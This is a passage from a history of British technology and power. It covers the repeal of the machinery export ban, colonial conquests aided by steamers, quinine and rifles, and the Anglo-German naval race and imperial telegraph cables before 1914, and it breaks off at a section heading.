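Joseph Hume, a radical member of Parliament, attacked the emigration ban in February 1824, in a debate that Hansard records under *Artizans machinery combination laws*. He quoted Adam Smith's view that a poor man's property is the strength and skill of his hands. Hume argued that a rich man could spend his whole fortune in France, but a weaver could not take his skill there. William Huskisson, the minister in charge of trade, agreed that the law had produced little except perjury. He said he knew of British masters and workmen in France who would have come home if they hadn't thought of themselves as outlaws.

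A committee of the House recommended repeal that May, finding the law unjust and nearly impossible to enforce, and Parliament abolished the emigration ban the same year. (Many accounts give 1825, but the statute is from 1824.)

The machinery ban lasted another nineteen years because the cotton and lace manufacturers wanted it. According to Hansard, when Hume presented a petition for repeal in December 1826, Colonel Robert Torrens, an economist who usually favoured free trade, spoke against it. He thought a country should keep any advantage that it alone possessed, and he also proposed a 50 percent duty on exported coal. Henry Warburton answered that nine-tenths of British machinery was already open to all Europe and that encyclopaedias printed drawings of it. Robert Peel, the home secretary, pointed out that inventors had improved the machines since the encyclopaedia came out. Warburton interjected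 that these improvements must then be secrets, and Peel asked why the country shouldn't profit by them.

Machine makers objected to the ban on exporting machinery. The mathematician Charles Babbage wrote in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book, that the ban sacrificed their interests to those of other manufacturers. Many industrialists opposed it partly because it pushed other countries to develop their own machines, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*.

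Huskisson compromised by letting the Board of Trade license machine exports. He allowed heavy machines that contained a lot of iron and refused light, ingenious ones. In practice, officials looked at the thickness of a screw. Steam engines and tools could be exported freely, but "tools" came to include planing machines up to thirty feet long and lathes that finished in hours what had taken weeks by hand. James Emerson Tennent, the member for Belfast, complained in 1841 that Britain was giving foreigners the tree while refusing them the fruit. He had visited a new machine works in Hamburg that had an English director and used English workmen, tools and coal.

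William Gladstone, who now ran the Board of Trade, moved the repeal in August 1843. In a speech reported in Hansard, he calculated what the ban was worth to British manufacturers. Machines made abroad cost up to 30 percent more than British ones. A foreign buyer of British machines would pay 10 percent for transport and 10 to 15 percent in import duty, so repeal would save him only 5 to 10 percent. Opponents of repeal had put machinery at no more than 5 percent of the value of the finished goods. Repeal would therefore make foreign cloth cheaper by 0.25 to 0.5 percent.

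This calculation was generous to Gladstone's side. Tennent had reported that a flax mill in Ghent cost about £8 a spindle, while a better one in Belfast would cost at most £5. That makes the foreign machine at least 60 percent more expensive, and on the same assumptions the saving comes to about 2 percent of the price of the cloth. Gladstone also left out that a better machine makes better yarn. Even so, 2 percent was a small saving, and hardly anyone obeyed the law.

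Gladstone's other evidence was commercial. An Italian buyer had told him three days earlier that he had sent his orders to Belgium because of the ban. According to the machine makers, manufacturers in Zurich had stopped building cotton machinery once Britain began to license its export, because they could not compete with Lancashire. They were still ready to order flax machinery from Leeds if they could get it without risk. On this evidence, exports could protect Britain's lead in making machines, since a foreigner who could buy a good machine had less reason to learn how to build one.

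When the proposal to lift the ban on exporting machines reached the House of Lords, the Earl of Stanhope objected to the government's case. According to Hansard, he said the government argued both that machines got out anyway, so repeal would change little, and that repeal would bring British makers a great deal of new business. Both claims could be true if the ban raised prices without stopping the trade, but then the ban was partly working as intended. Stanhope also remarked that too few lords were present to form a jury. The Commons had voted 96 to 18 for the bill's second reading, and the Lords passed the repeal that August as a clause in a customs bill.

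### Free trade from a position of strength

Britain ended its ban on exporting machinery while its share of world manufacturing was still rising. One reason was that supporters of repeal expected Britain to remain the cheapest place to make machines, because it had the coal and iron and because machine makers settle near the factories they supply. Another reason was diplomacy. Henry Labouchere, a former president of the Board of Trade, recalled a French negotiator telling him how hard it was to persuade the French public that Britain wanted fair terms of trade while it kept the ban.

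The manufacturers cared even more about the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. These raised the price of bread and so, the manufacturers believed, the wages they had to pay. Charles Hindley, who led the opposition to Gladstone's bill, said he would gladly support it if the government repealed the Corn Laws. Peel, by then prime minister, repealed them in 1846, and in 1849 Parliament abolished most of the old rules that reserved trade for British ships. In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List had accused Britain of climbing to greatness by protection and then promoting free trade to kick away the ladder, so that nobody else could follow.

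Friedrich List was right that Britain used protection in its rise. In 1721 Parliament banned most printed cotton cloth to protect English wool and silk from Indian imports, and the laws against exporting machines came from the same thinking. But neither policy amounted to a plan for supremacy. The inventors were private individuals hoping for profit. Parliament extended the export ban one trade at a time, often because manufacturers in that trade had asked for it, and dropped it once most of them no longer cared about it.

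The government was also unwilling to pay for enforcement. Hindley suggested that machine makers regularly give the authorities a list of every machine they built, which would have made smuggling much harder. Stanhope made a similar proposal in the Lords, but the government went ahead with repeal. Gladstone said that proper inspection of exports would need an enormous increase in the customs service, at an expense the country would never endure. The state could have afforded the officers, since it had spent far more to defeat Napoleon, but it didn't think protecting the secret was worth the money.

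Some speakers on both sides of the export debate wanted Britain to stay permanently ahead. Torrens wanted to keep the best machines at home, while Labouchere wanted to sell them to everyone and make England "the workshop of the world". They disagreed about which industry should have the advantage, but neither proposed using it to command other governments.

Another member had warned in 1826 that people might discover how much the ban had protected them only once it was gone. But Britain's share of world manufacturing kept rising after the ban was repealed in 1843, from 19.9 percent in 1860 to 22.9 percent in 1880. By 1900 it had fallen to 18.5 percent, behind the United States at 23.6 percent, while Germany had reached 13.2 percent. British machine makers had been exporting freely for more than half a century by then, so the repeal is unlikely to have caused the decline.

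## Steamboats, quinine and rifles in Britain's colonial conquests, 1750 to 1914

Britain's lead in spinning and ironmaking did little at first for its soldiers. In the 1830s they still carried a musket much like the one the army used at Blenheim in 1704. Yet by then the East India Company, a London trading firm with its own army, controlled most of India. Britain therefore made its largest conquest before it had the weapons usually credited with building Europe's empires.

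### India and Afghanistan with the old weapons

In June 1757 Robert Clive, commanding about 3,000 men for the East India Company, most of them Indian, beat an army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey, in Bengal. Only about twenty of his men died, mainly because he had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, an enemy general, who kept his troops out of the fighting. The Company won a much harder battle at Buxar in 1764, and the Mughal emperor then granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It used the money to hire Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, whom it drilled in the European way and usually paid on time. By 1803 its army had about 200,000 men.

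The Company's enemies had comparable weapons. Mysore, in the south, fired iron-cased rockets that flew further than European ones, and after the British took its capital in 1799, William Congreve developed a British version. The Marathas, the strongest power in central India, had excellent cannon and infantry trained by French officers. At Assaye in 1803 they killed or wounded about a third of the men Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, led into action. Headrick therefore credits the conquest to tactics and organisation. Connections argues that he still underestimates how much Indians did to maintain the empire. The criticism seems fair, since Indians did most of the fighting and paid most of the taxes.

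The same methods failed in Afghanistan. In 1839 a British and Indian army put a friendly ruler on the throne in Kabul, but an uprising forced the army out. On 6 January 1842 about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 civilians set off for Jalalabad, about 90 miles away. Afghans shot at them in the snowbound passes with jezails, long-barrelled muskets that outranged the British ones. A week later one European, the surgeon William Brydon, rode into Jalalabad. The Afghans took some prisoners, but most of the column died. Hoffman blames poor supply, and tactics that suited neither the mountains nor a guerrilla war.

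France had similar trouble in Algeria, where it needed about 100,000 soldiers by the late 1840s. Headrick sees these campaigns, along with many failed attempts to enter tropical Africa, as showing the limit of what Europeans could do with drill and muskets.

### Steamboats and the First Opium War

Headrick complains in *Imperialism and Technology* that historians wrote at length about why Europeans wanted colonies but took their ability to get them for granted. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), he had argued that the conquests became possible because inventions removed specific obstacles. The first was the difficulty of travelling up rivers, which steam overcame. Sailing ships had given Europeans control of the open sea but were too awkward for rivers, so European power often ended at the coast, according to Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies*. A steamer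 could travel upstream and against the wind while towing other ships.

Britain used steamers on a large scale in China, in a war that began over opium. In 1839 Lin Zexu, an imperial commissioner, made British merchants at Canton hand over their opium. According to pdavis.nl's *Anglo-Chinese War ("Opium war") of 1838*, they surrendered 20,283 chests, said to be worth £2.5 million, and Lin had the opium destroyed. Britain responded by sending a fleet.

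The *Nemesis* joined the British fleet in November 1840. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, John Laird of Birkenhead had built her as an experiment, and she was the first warship made entirely of iron. She belonged to the East India Company and was the first iron steamer to round the Cape of Good Hope. She carried two 32-pounder guns, several smaller ones and a launcher for Congreve's rockets. Her main advantage was her flat bottom, which let her float in about five or six feet of water and go where the navy's big sailing ships would have run aground.

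On 7 January 1841, about 1,500 British and Indian troops attacked the forts at Chuenpee, below Canton. The *Nemesis* meanwhile steamed into the shallows of Anson's Bay, where a squadron of Chinese war junks lay. One of her rockets hit a large junk and blew up its magazine. With help from the boats of four sailing ships, her crew destroyed most of the squadron, and the British captured the forts. About 280 Chinese died that day, while the British had 38 wounded and no dead.

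This victory didn't end the war, because the Chinese government could withstand the loss of forts in the far south. In 1842 the British went up the Yangtze. Hoffman writes that their steamers fought their way upriver, towing armed sailing ships that bombarded the shore. In July the British reached the Grand Canal, which carried Beijing's grain, and cut off the supply. In August, seven months after Britain's retreat from Kabul, China, the most populous state in the world, signed a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong, an indemnity and better terms of trade. Britain won largely because its ships could reach a supply route that China could not do without.

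The British also relied on sailing ships, which carried most of the heavy guns. Only 14 of the 48 British warships, transports and supply ships on the coast at the end of the war were steamers. The Chinese tried to copy the steamers, and at Wusong in June 1842 the British met war junks with paddle wheels. Chinese shipwrights could copy the wheels but could not build the engines, so men inside the hull turned the wheels by hand.

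The steamers did not protect soldiers from disease either. In the second half of 1840, fever and dysentery killed over 400 British and Indian soldiers on the island of Chusan, far more than died in the fighting that year.

### Quinine and the fevers of Africa

In West Africa, disease was a greater obstacle than any army. In 1832 Macgregor Laird, the shipbuilder's brother, took two steamers up the Niger with 48 Europeans, and 39 of them died. The navy tried again in 1841 with three steamers, and fever killed more than 40 of about 150 Europeans. The boats worked well on both expeditions, so the deaths are strong evidence that steam alone could not open the interior to Europeans.

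Quinine comes from the bark of the cinchona, an Andean tree. French chemists isolated it in 1820, but most doctors gave it too late and in small doses. When William Baikie took the steamer *Pleiad* up the Niger in 1854, he had the Europeans on board take quinine every day, before anyone fell ill, and all of them came home. With so few people on one voyage, this could have been luck, but later expeditions that followed his example also lost far fewer men.

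According to Hoffman, some 97 percent of British soldiers in West Africa died or had to leave the army in 1823–1836, but by 1909–1913 the death rate was below 1 percent. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the first includes men who survived but were too ill to serve. Quinine was only part of the reason for the improvement. Doctors had worked out by the end of the nineteenth century that mosquitoes carry malaria, and armies had learned to supply clean water.

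The Andean republics tried to keep cinchona to themselves, much as Britain had tried to keep the water frame, and both efforts failed. British and Dutch collectors took seeds and plants out in the 1850s and 1860s, and Dutch cinchona plantations in Java eventually produced most of the world's quinine.

### From the musket to the Maxim gun

A soldier with a flintlock musket fired two or three shots a minute, stood up to reload and could rarely hit a man 100 yards away. Rain made the gun useless. In May 1841 a company of sepoys, cut off near Canton in a storm, could not fire at the villagers surrounding them. Marines rescued them with the new percussion muskets, which used a percussion cap, a small copper cup of explosive that went off in any weather.

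Rifling, a spiral groove inside the barrel, spins the bullet and keeps it straight. It had existed for centuries, but the bullet had to fit tightly and was slow to ram down the barrel. Around 1850 European armies adopted a bullet that slid in easily and expanded when fired, which raised the useful range to several hundred yards. Breech-loaders, which open at the rear, came next. A soldier could load one lying down and fire ten or more times a minute. In the war of 1866, Prussian soldiers with breech-loaders shot down Austrians who still had to stand up to reload.

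Britain had a breech-loader in service that same year, and the better Martini-Henry from 1871. Magazine rifles, which hold several cartridges, followed in the 1880s. In 1884 Hiram Maxim, an American working in London, built a machine gun that used its own recoil to reload and fired about 500 rounds a minute. Hoffman compares the weapons by an index of theoretical killing power. On this index, an infantry rifle of the First World War scores over ten times as high as an eighteenth-century flintlock, and a machine gun nearly a hundred times as high. The index ignores cover, terrain and what the enemy does, so it is a poor guide to who would win a battle.

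The United States made guns with interchangeable parts before Britain did, so in 1854 the British government equipped its new rifle factory at Enfield with American machinery and brought over Americans to train the workers. British rifles were never far ahead of French or German ones. Britain's lead over the people it was conquering came from competition among industrial states, in which those people had no part.

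These weapons improved while western Europe was mostly at peace, which is hard to explain with Hoffman's tournament model, in which rulers improve their weapons by fighting. He extends the model so that two rulers arm themselves and then divide the prize without a war. Their combined military effort is *dP*/*C*, where *P* is the prize, *C* is the sum of the two rulers' costs per unit of effort, and *d* is the fraction of the prize that would survive a war. In the earlier example, the prize was 100 and each ruler paid 1 per unit, so their combined effort was 50. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, their combined effort falls to 40. But if better tax collection and conscription halve each ruler's cost, it rises to 80, still without a war. Hoffman estimates that the great powers' military spending, adjusted for inflation, grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1816 and 1913, or about fivefold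 in total. Because of better science and engineering, each pound also bought more improvement than before.

### Omdurman

In the 1880s the Mahdists, a Muslim movement in the Sudan, drove out the Egyptians who ruled it and killed the British general Charles Gordon at Khartoum. In 1896 Britain, which had occupied Egypt in 1882, sent Herbert Kitchener, commander of the Egyptian army, to retake the Sudan. He built a railway across the desert as he advanced. On 2 September 1898 he met the main Mahdist army outside the Mahdist capital, Omdurman. The details of the forces below come from British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*.

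| | Kitchener | The Khalifa Abdullah |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 8,200 British, 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese | About 50,000 |
| Artillery | 44 guns, plus 36 on ten steamers | Unknown |
| Maxim guns | 20, plus 24 on the steamers | None |
| Dead | 48 | About 9,700 |
| Wounded | 434 | 10,000 to 16,000 |

In *The River War*, his history of the campaign, Winston Churchill attributes the Khalifa's defeat at Omdurman to an enormous misjudgement of modern weapons. About 14,000 men attacked across an open plain in daylight. The British infantry, armed with the Lee-Metford magazine rifle, stopped them at about 800 yards. Kitchener's Sudanese battalions had only the older Martini-Henry, and the attackers facing them came within 300 yards, or 500 according to EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman*. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as a battle provides, and the newer rifle stopped attackers several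 hundred yards farther away. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Omdurman*, the British also had cordite cartridges, which made so little smoke that the men could still see their targets after the first volleys.

According to EBSCO, only a rash cavalry charge by the 21st Lancers put any of Kitchener's men in danger. Churchill, who rode in that charge, described other dangerous moments. The Camel Corps, slower on rocky ground than the Mahdists on foot, nearly lost the race to the river until a gunboat opened fire on its pursuers. Later, two Mahdist forces attacked a brigade of Sudanese and Egyptian troops from different sides. Its men fired wildly and had scarcely three rounds each left when a British regiment reached them. Churchill thought the brigade's position would have been almost hopeless if the two attacks had come at the same time, though he doubted this would have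 changed the battle's outcome. He called Omdurman a triumph of "the arms of science", and after riding over the field three days later, he wrote that the Mahdist dead were "as brave men as ever walked the earth".

Many Mahdists had rifles too, mostly captured from Egyptian armies in the 1880s, but they could not make good ammunition for them. Churchill writes that officers examined bullet holes in a Mahdist steamer soon after the battle. They knew Europeans had fired on it because the bullets had nickel jackets. Local fighters used rough lead, old iron or bits of telegraph wire.

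### The price of conquest and the land it brought

The reconquest of the Sudan cost 2,354,354 Egyptian pounds, each worth slightly more than a pound sterling. Half of that went on the railway, which Egypt kept, and less than 7 percent on gunboats. Britain contributed £800,000, first as a loan and then as a gift, and Egypt paid the rest. Churchill thought no nation had ever gained such satisfaction more cheaply. He also estimated that perhaps 300,000 people died during fourteen years of war in the Sudan.

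Other conquests were cheaper still. In 1893 Cecil Rhodes, who ran the British South Africa Company, paid for a force of 700 Europeans to invade the Ndebele kingdom in what is now Zimbabwe. They used machine guns to defeat an army of 5,000, many of whom had rifles. The Ndebele suffered over thirty times as many casualties as the invaders. Holding territory could also be cheap. By one calculation Hoffman cites, French West Africa took 0.29 percent of France's annual budget.

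Headrick's claim is mainly about these costs. Traders, missionaries and ambitious officers had long wanted territory. Once a few hundred men with Maxim guns could take a kingdom, a government could agree to conquest without raising taxes or sending an army of 100,000. Even with cheap conquests, the British Empire made no profit between 1880 and 1912, according to research that Hoffman summarises. It needed a subsidy, which moved money from middle-class taxpayers to the upper classes.

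In an estimate that Headrick cites, the share of the world's land controlled by Europeans and their descendants rose from 35 percent in 1800 to 84.4 percent in 1914. This includes Europe itself, the whole Russian Empire and former colonies such as the United States. Britain's empire covered a little under a quarter of the world's land in 1914.

Hoffman traced both figures to a 1973 book by D. K. Fieldhouse, who gave no source for them. Hoffman's own calculation for 1914 gives between 83 and 84.4 percent, which supports the later figure. His estimates for 1800 range from 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they actually controlled. On the highest estimate, Europeans already controlled half the world before any of Headrick's nineteenth-century tools existed, and added about another third of the world afterwards.

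### Rifles in other hands

The British knew that their lead depended on keeping modern weapons from others. Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, partly over the greased cartridges for a new rifle. After crushing the revolt, the British took most of the artillery away from Indian troops and for decades gave them rifles a generation older than those of British regiments. In Brussels in 1890, the European powers agreed to restrict firearm imports into most of Africa. In the 1899 agreement on governing the Sudan, which Churchill reprints, Britain and Egypt promised to pay special attention to enforcing these restrictions.

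A badly led force could still lose with breech-loading rifles. On 22 January 1879, in Zululand in southern Africa, the British commander Lord Chelmsford marched off with half his army and left about 1,800 men in an unfortified camp at Isandlwana. They had Martini-Henry rifles and two field guns. Some 20,000 Zulus, fighting mostly with spears, surrounded them and killed over 1,300. Britain could replace its losses, but the Zulus could not. In July about 5,000 British troops, drawn up in a square with artillery and Gatling guns, destroyed the main Zulu army at Ulundi in under an hour. About a dozen of the British force were killed.

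Ethiopia was a more serious problem for the Europeans because it had bought their weapons. The emperor Menelik II spent years collecting rifles from French, Russian and Italian suppliers. Italy gave him thousands, hoping to make him a client. Churchill says that the arms Menelik used against the Italians came mainly through French channels, which suited France because it was competing with Britain and Italy in the region. The arms restrictions that the European powers had agreed at Brussels could not work when one of them wanted a rival to lose.

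On 1 March 1896 an Italian army of about 17,000, including Eritrean troops, advanced at night on Menelik's camp at Adwa. Its columns had poor maps and lost contact with one another. By morning they faced about 100,000 Ethiopians, most with rifles and some with modern artillery. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died. The Ethiopians may have lost nearly as many, so the losses were far less one-sided than at Omdurman. But Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October and did not invade again until 1935, when it had aircraft and poison gas. Connections finds Headrick's treatment of Ethiopia too brief, and treats Adwa as a case of overconfident invaders wasting their advantage. The Italians were certainly overconfident, but the British had been just as careless at Isandlwana and still won that war within six months. Menelik's rifles, and an army large enough to defend the whole country,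 probably explain the difference.

Owning guns was not enough to stop colonial conquest. The Ndebele had rifles and lost badly. In West Africa, Samori Touré's blacksmiths copied French repeating rifles by hand. He resisted France for some sixteen years, but his workshops could never match a factory, and the French captured him in 1898. New guns sometimes made an army less effective. According to Connections, Headrick finds that warriors often gave up spears and bows they used very effectively, because a gun let them stay further from the enemy.

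### Power over nature and power over people

Headrick concludes that power over nature may be permanent, while power over people is often short-lived. A steamer's engine works as well on its hundredth voyage up a river as on its first, but the people along the river can adapt. They may buy the same rifles, as Menelik did, or stop attacking across open ground and fight from mountains, forests and cities. Princeton University Press's summary of his later book, *Power over Peoples*, adds that a technology is effective only in a particular environment, so a lead in one place may be worth little in another. By the early twentieth century, Headrick writes, non-Western peoples were acquiring weapons and tactics like those that had beaten them, and Western states turned to aircraft to regain their advantage.

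The Khalifa died fighting in 1899, and British power in the Sudan lasted another 57 years, until independence in 1956. Many of the African colonies that Europeans conquered in the 1880s and 1890s lasted between 60 and 80 years. That was longer than Britain's industrial lead over Germany or France, and long enough for Europeans to redraw most of Africa's borders.

Some critics object to how Headrick presents his case. *Book Review 388* (2017), a blogger's review, doubts the claim in *The Tools of Empire* that historians had neglected technology. It points out that the imperialists themselves were sure of technology's importance, and quotes the American novelist Richard Harding Davis, who wrote of civilising people with a Krag, the US Army's rifle. Englewood Review of Books' *Daniel Hedrick* (the misspelling is in its title) raises the concern that a survey of six centuries oversimplifies,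 though it acknowledges that he gives many warnings. Connections lists factual errors and says that his map of empires in Africa is almost entirely wrong, but finds his chapters on industrial technology overwhelmingly convincing.

The timing of the rush for African territory is harder for Headrick to explain. Gunboats had proved effective by 1842, quinine by the 1850s and breech-loaders by 1871, but the rush came after 1880. Fieldhouse wondered why it happened in those decades. Part of the answer may be that all the tools had to be available together. But Hoffman points to two causes that were not technological, lobbying and a widespread belief among Europe's leaders that their nations needed colonies to compete. Headrick accepts that motives mattered as well, and calls technology necessary but not sufficient.

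Even the claim that technology was necessary depends on what counts as technology. Hoffman defines gunpowder technology as everything that made victory more likely, including tactics, training and administration. Technology in that sense can explain almost any victory. Headrick also defines technology broadly, but in discussing India he treats tactics and organisation as rivals to the technological explanation. The narrower claim, that better equipment was necessary, is more useful because it can be tested against individual battles and proved wrong. It holds for the Yangtze, the Niger and Omdurman, where Europeans could not have done the same with the equipment of 1800, but it fails for Plassey and Buxar.

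## The British navy, the telegraph cables and the German challenge, 1850 to 1918

Menelik kept the Italians out of Ethiopia with European rifles. France, Russia and Germany made their own rifles, steamships and heavy guns, so Britain never had as large a lead over them as it had over the Khalifa at Omdurman. Its army was also small by European standards. Against the other great powers it relied on the world's largest navy and, from the 1860s, on undersea telegraph cables. British companies owned most of these cables, and every government used them.

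### The ironclad race with France

France was often first with new kinds of warship. In 1850 it launched the *Napoléon*, the first battleship designed around a steam-driven screw propeller. In November 1859 it launched the *Gloire*, a wooden ship with iron plates about 12 centimetres thick on her sides. When she entered service the following August, Britain had no ship that could fight her on equal terms. Her shells could set Britain's wooden battleships alight, and their guns could do little damage to her armour.

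Britain's answer, the *Warrior*, was ready about fourteen months later. Its armour was about as thick, but its hull was entirely iron, so it could be much larger, at about 9,000 tons to the *Gloire*'s 5,600. French designers wanted iron hulls too, but French ironworks couldn't supply enough good iron, and most early French ironclads had wooden hulls under their armour. Britain soon had more ironclads than France. After Prussia beat France in 1871, the French had to put their army first.

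Britain therefore led France in shipbuilding capacity more than in ideas. Baldwin Walker, responsible for the navy's ship designs, had turned this into a policy in 1858. He argued that a country with so many ships should not introduce a type that made them worthless until a foreign power forced it to. Britain could then catch up by building faster.

### The two-power standard

In the 1880s the torpedo boat seemed to threaten the battleship, because a small, cheap vessel could sink an expensive one. France almost stopped building armoured ships. In a Commons speech of March 1889, recorded in Hansard, Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the navy, said he had once hoped the *Nile* and the *Trafalgar* would be the last battleships Britain laid down. But quick-firing guns and new explosives had led everyone to start building battleships again, and he said supremacy at sea "is measured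 by the number of battle ships we can put into line".

Hamilton proposed that the British navy should be at least equal to those of any two other countries. He presented this two-power standard as what earlier ministers had always meant, but it had become much more expensive to meet. They had faced one considerable naval power in Europe, and he faced four or five. He also wanted a margin above the standard because a ship, unlike an army, does not depend on roads and frontiers. It carries its own stores and can join an enemy fleet anywhere without warning.

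The government asked for £21.5 million. According to Hansard, £11.5 million would come from the ordinary naval budget over five years and £10 million from a separate fund over seven, which would make the programme awkward for a later Parliament to cancel. The money paid for ten battleships and dozens of smaller vessels.

Britain probably didn't need them all. In May, one critic quoted Hamilton's own figures for armoured ships back at him. According to Hansard, Britain would have 311,000 tons in April 1890, against 184,000 for France, 100,000 for Italy and 73,000 for Russia. France and Italy together would have 284,000, so Britain already met the standard with almost a tenth to spare. Another member, also recorded in Hansard, said that the standard had shocked him. He pointed out that a more valuable fleet loses more value each year, so Parliament would have to spend more for ever just to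 stay level.

Haas and Witkoski (2023) conclude that Britain unwittingly started a European arms race. New French and Russian naval programmes soon threatened to leave Britain below its new standard, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site, and the Admiralty was asking for more battleships within about four years of the standard's adoption. William Gladstone, then prime minister for the fourth time, thought the navy was strong enough. He resigned in 1894, partly because his cabinet disagreed.

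### The *Dreadnought*

Admiral John Fisher, who ran the navy from 1904, abandoned Walker's policy of waiting. Battleships of the time carried four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the fleet in December 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side. Steam turbines, invented by the English engineer Charles Parsons, gave the ship a speed of 21 knots, about three more than older battleships. Britain then had nearly fifty fairly modern battleships and Germany about twenty. The *Dreadnought* made all of them second-rate, and Britain lost the most because it had the most old ships. Retired admirals accused Fisher of scrapping his own fleet.

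He defended the *Dreadnought* by arguing that another country was about to build a ship like it. The US Congress had authorised two battleships with only heavy guns in March 1905, seven months before work on the *Dreadnought*'s hull began, and Japan was planning another. If the old ships were going to become obsolete anyway, Britain could at least choose when. The navy built the *Dreadnought* in about fourteen months, compared with the usual three years or so for a battleship.

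Germany's first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, so Fisher's lead lasted less than three years. Germany already made more steel than Britain and led the world in chemicals, and it had little trouble copying the design. A later study contrasts this with China's slower progress in copying American stealth aircraft. Private firms also sold technology in both directions. British ships had used armour made by a process from the German steelmaker Krupp since the 1890s, and Germany's first battlecruiser, the *Von der Tann*, had Parsons turbines. The new ships were too large for the Kiel Canal between the Baltic and the North Sea, so Germany had to widen it, an expensive project that it finished in June 1914.

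### Tirpitz's calculation

Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of the German naval office in 1897 and told Kaiser Wilhelm II that England was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. According to The New York Review of Books, the Kaiser was receptive, having read *The Influence of Sea Power upon History*, in which the American officer Alfred Mahan argued that no country could lead the world without command of the sea. A law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and another in 1900 raised the number to 38. The laws also set the age at which the navy would replace each ship, which made it hard for the German parliament to cut naval spending later.

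The memorandum that accompanied the 1900 law argued that Germany needed a fleet strong enough to make war dangerous even for the greatest sea power. Britain might win, but it would lose so many ships that it could no longer face its other rivals. Tirpitz believed this risk would make Britain avoid a war and treat Germany with more respect. He did not expect to match the whole British navy, but he assumed that Britain would have to leave many ships in distant waters, while Germany could keep nearly all of its own in the North Sea.

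Tirpitz's plan depended heavily on Britain losing many ships even if it destroyed the German fleet. Suppose Britain has 30 battleships, Germany 20, and France and Russia 20 between them. If Britain loses a dozen ships in defeating Germany, it has 18 left, fewer than France and Russia combined. But a formula published in 1914 by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester implies much lighter British losses. If all the ships are equally good and can all fire at once, the number of ships the winner has left is the square root of the difference between the squares of the two fleets. For 30 against 20, that is √(900 − 400), or about 22. Britain would lose only about eight ships and still outnumber the combined French and Russian fleets. Real battles are more complicated than the formula assumes.

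The table shows how many ships of the new type each navy had in commission. Battlecruisers had guns as heavy as a battleship's, or nearly as heavy, but had less armour so that they could go faster. Published counts often differ by a ship or two because some authors count a new ship only from when it was ready to fight.

| End of year | British battleships | British battlecruisers | German battleships | German battlecruisers |
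|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1907 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1908 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1909 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1910 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1911 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 1912 | 15 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 1913 | 18 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| August 1914 | 20 | 9 | 14 | 4 |

In March 1909 the British government warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 ships by the spring of 1912. The public panicked, and the cabinet, which had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six, ordered eight. Germany came closest to matching Britain at the end of 1911, when it had nine ships to Britain's 14. By August 1914 Britain's lead had grown from five ships to eleven, though it still had only about 1.6 ships for each German one. Churchill, who became navy minister in 1911, had by then told Parliament that Britain aimed to have a fleet 60 percent larger than Germany's, a goal that replaced the two-power standard.

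Tirpitz's plan failed mainly because Britain came to terms with the rivals he was counting on to keep its fleet dispersed. It allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Japan had meanwhile sunk most of Russia's fleet with British-built battleships. Britain could then bring its best ships home. The coalition balanced against Germany in the usual way, except that it included the state with the largest navy. Germany also had land frontiers with France and Russia, and from 1912 its army took a growing share of the defence budget.

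The two fleets met in strength only once, at Jutland in the North Sea on 31 May 1916. Britain had 37 of the new ships there and Germany 21. Britain lost three battlecruisers and some 6,000 men, and Germany lost one battlecruiser, an old battleship and some 2,500 men. German ships withstood damage better, and many British shells broke up on German armour. But the German fleet returned to port, and the British blockade continued.

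German submarines were a greater danger than Tirpitz's battleships. Britain's own battleships, by which Hamilton had measured supremacy, were of little help against them. In April 1917 submarines sank over 800,000 tons of merchant shipping, and the rate fell only after Britain organised merchant ships into escorted convoys.

### How the cables gave Britain power

The first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic was laid in 1866, and by 1870 a message could go by cable from London to Bombay. British firms had the capital and the factories. They also had the customers, because British merchants and colonial officials sent more overseas messages than anyone else. The cables were insulated with gutta-percha, a tree gum from Southeast Asia that traders sold mostly through Singapore, a British port. The historian Ahvenainen puts the British share of all submarine cables at about 80 percent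 until the First World War. British companies also owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships in 1896, according to ZME Science.

A message on a long route passed through several stations, where clerks relayed it. Whoever employed the clerks could copy, delay or refuse it, and whoever ruled the shore could decide which cables landed there. In September 1898, soon after Omdurman, Kitchener met a small French expedition at Fashoda on the upper Nile, where both countries claimed the land. Kitchener could telegraph London through Egypt, but the French commander had no line of his own. The French government therefore got its first news about its men at Fashoda from Kitchener, who said they were short of supplies and ammunition. France backed down that November, chiefly because it couldn't fight the British navy, but Kitchener's report did not help its case. A year later, during the Boer War,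 Britain censored cable traffic to southern Africa, including other countries' messages.

British governments worried that others could do the same to them, so they wanted a route that touched only British soil. The hardest part was the Pacific. The Pacific Cable Committee, which planned the line in the 1890s, rejected a station at Honolulu because Hawaii wasn't British. It preferred a single stretch from Vancouver to Fanning Island. That stretch needed 3,561 of the route's roughly 7,986 nautical miles of cable, and stopping at Honolulu would have shortened it by about a quarter. The Canadian engineer Sandford Fleming, the line's chief promoter, wanted governments to own the whole imperial system. He recalled in *Our Empire Cables* that the completion of the Pacific cable on 31 October 1902 let a telegram go round the world for the first time. People called the route the All Red Line, after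 the colour of the empire on British maps.

Britain's cable network had many spare routes. An enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa, according to Oxford's Museum of the History of Science. Germany depended on far fewer cables, and Britain had kept its freedom to attack them. The Spectator (1911) noted that Britain had declined every invitation to recognise the neutrality of cables in war.

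### August 1914 and the Zimmermann telegram

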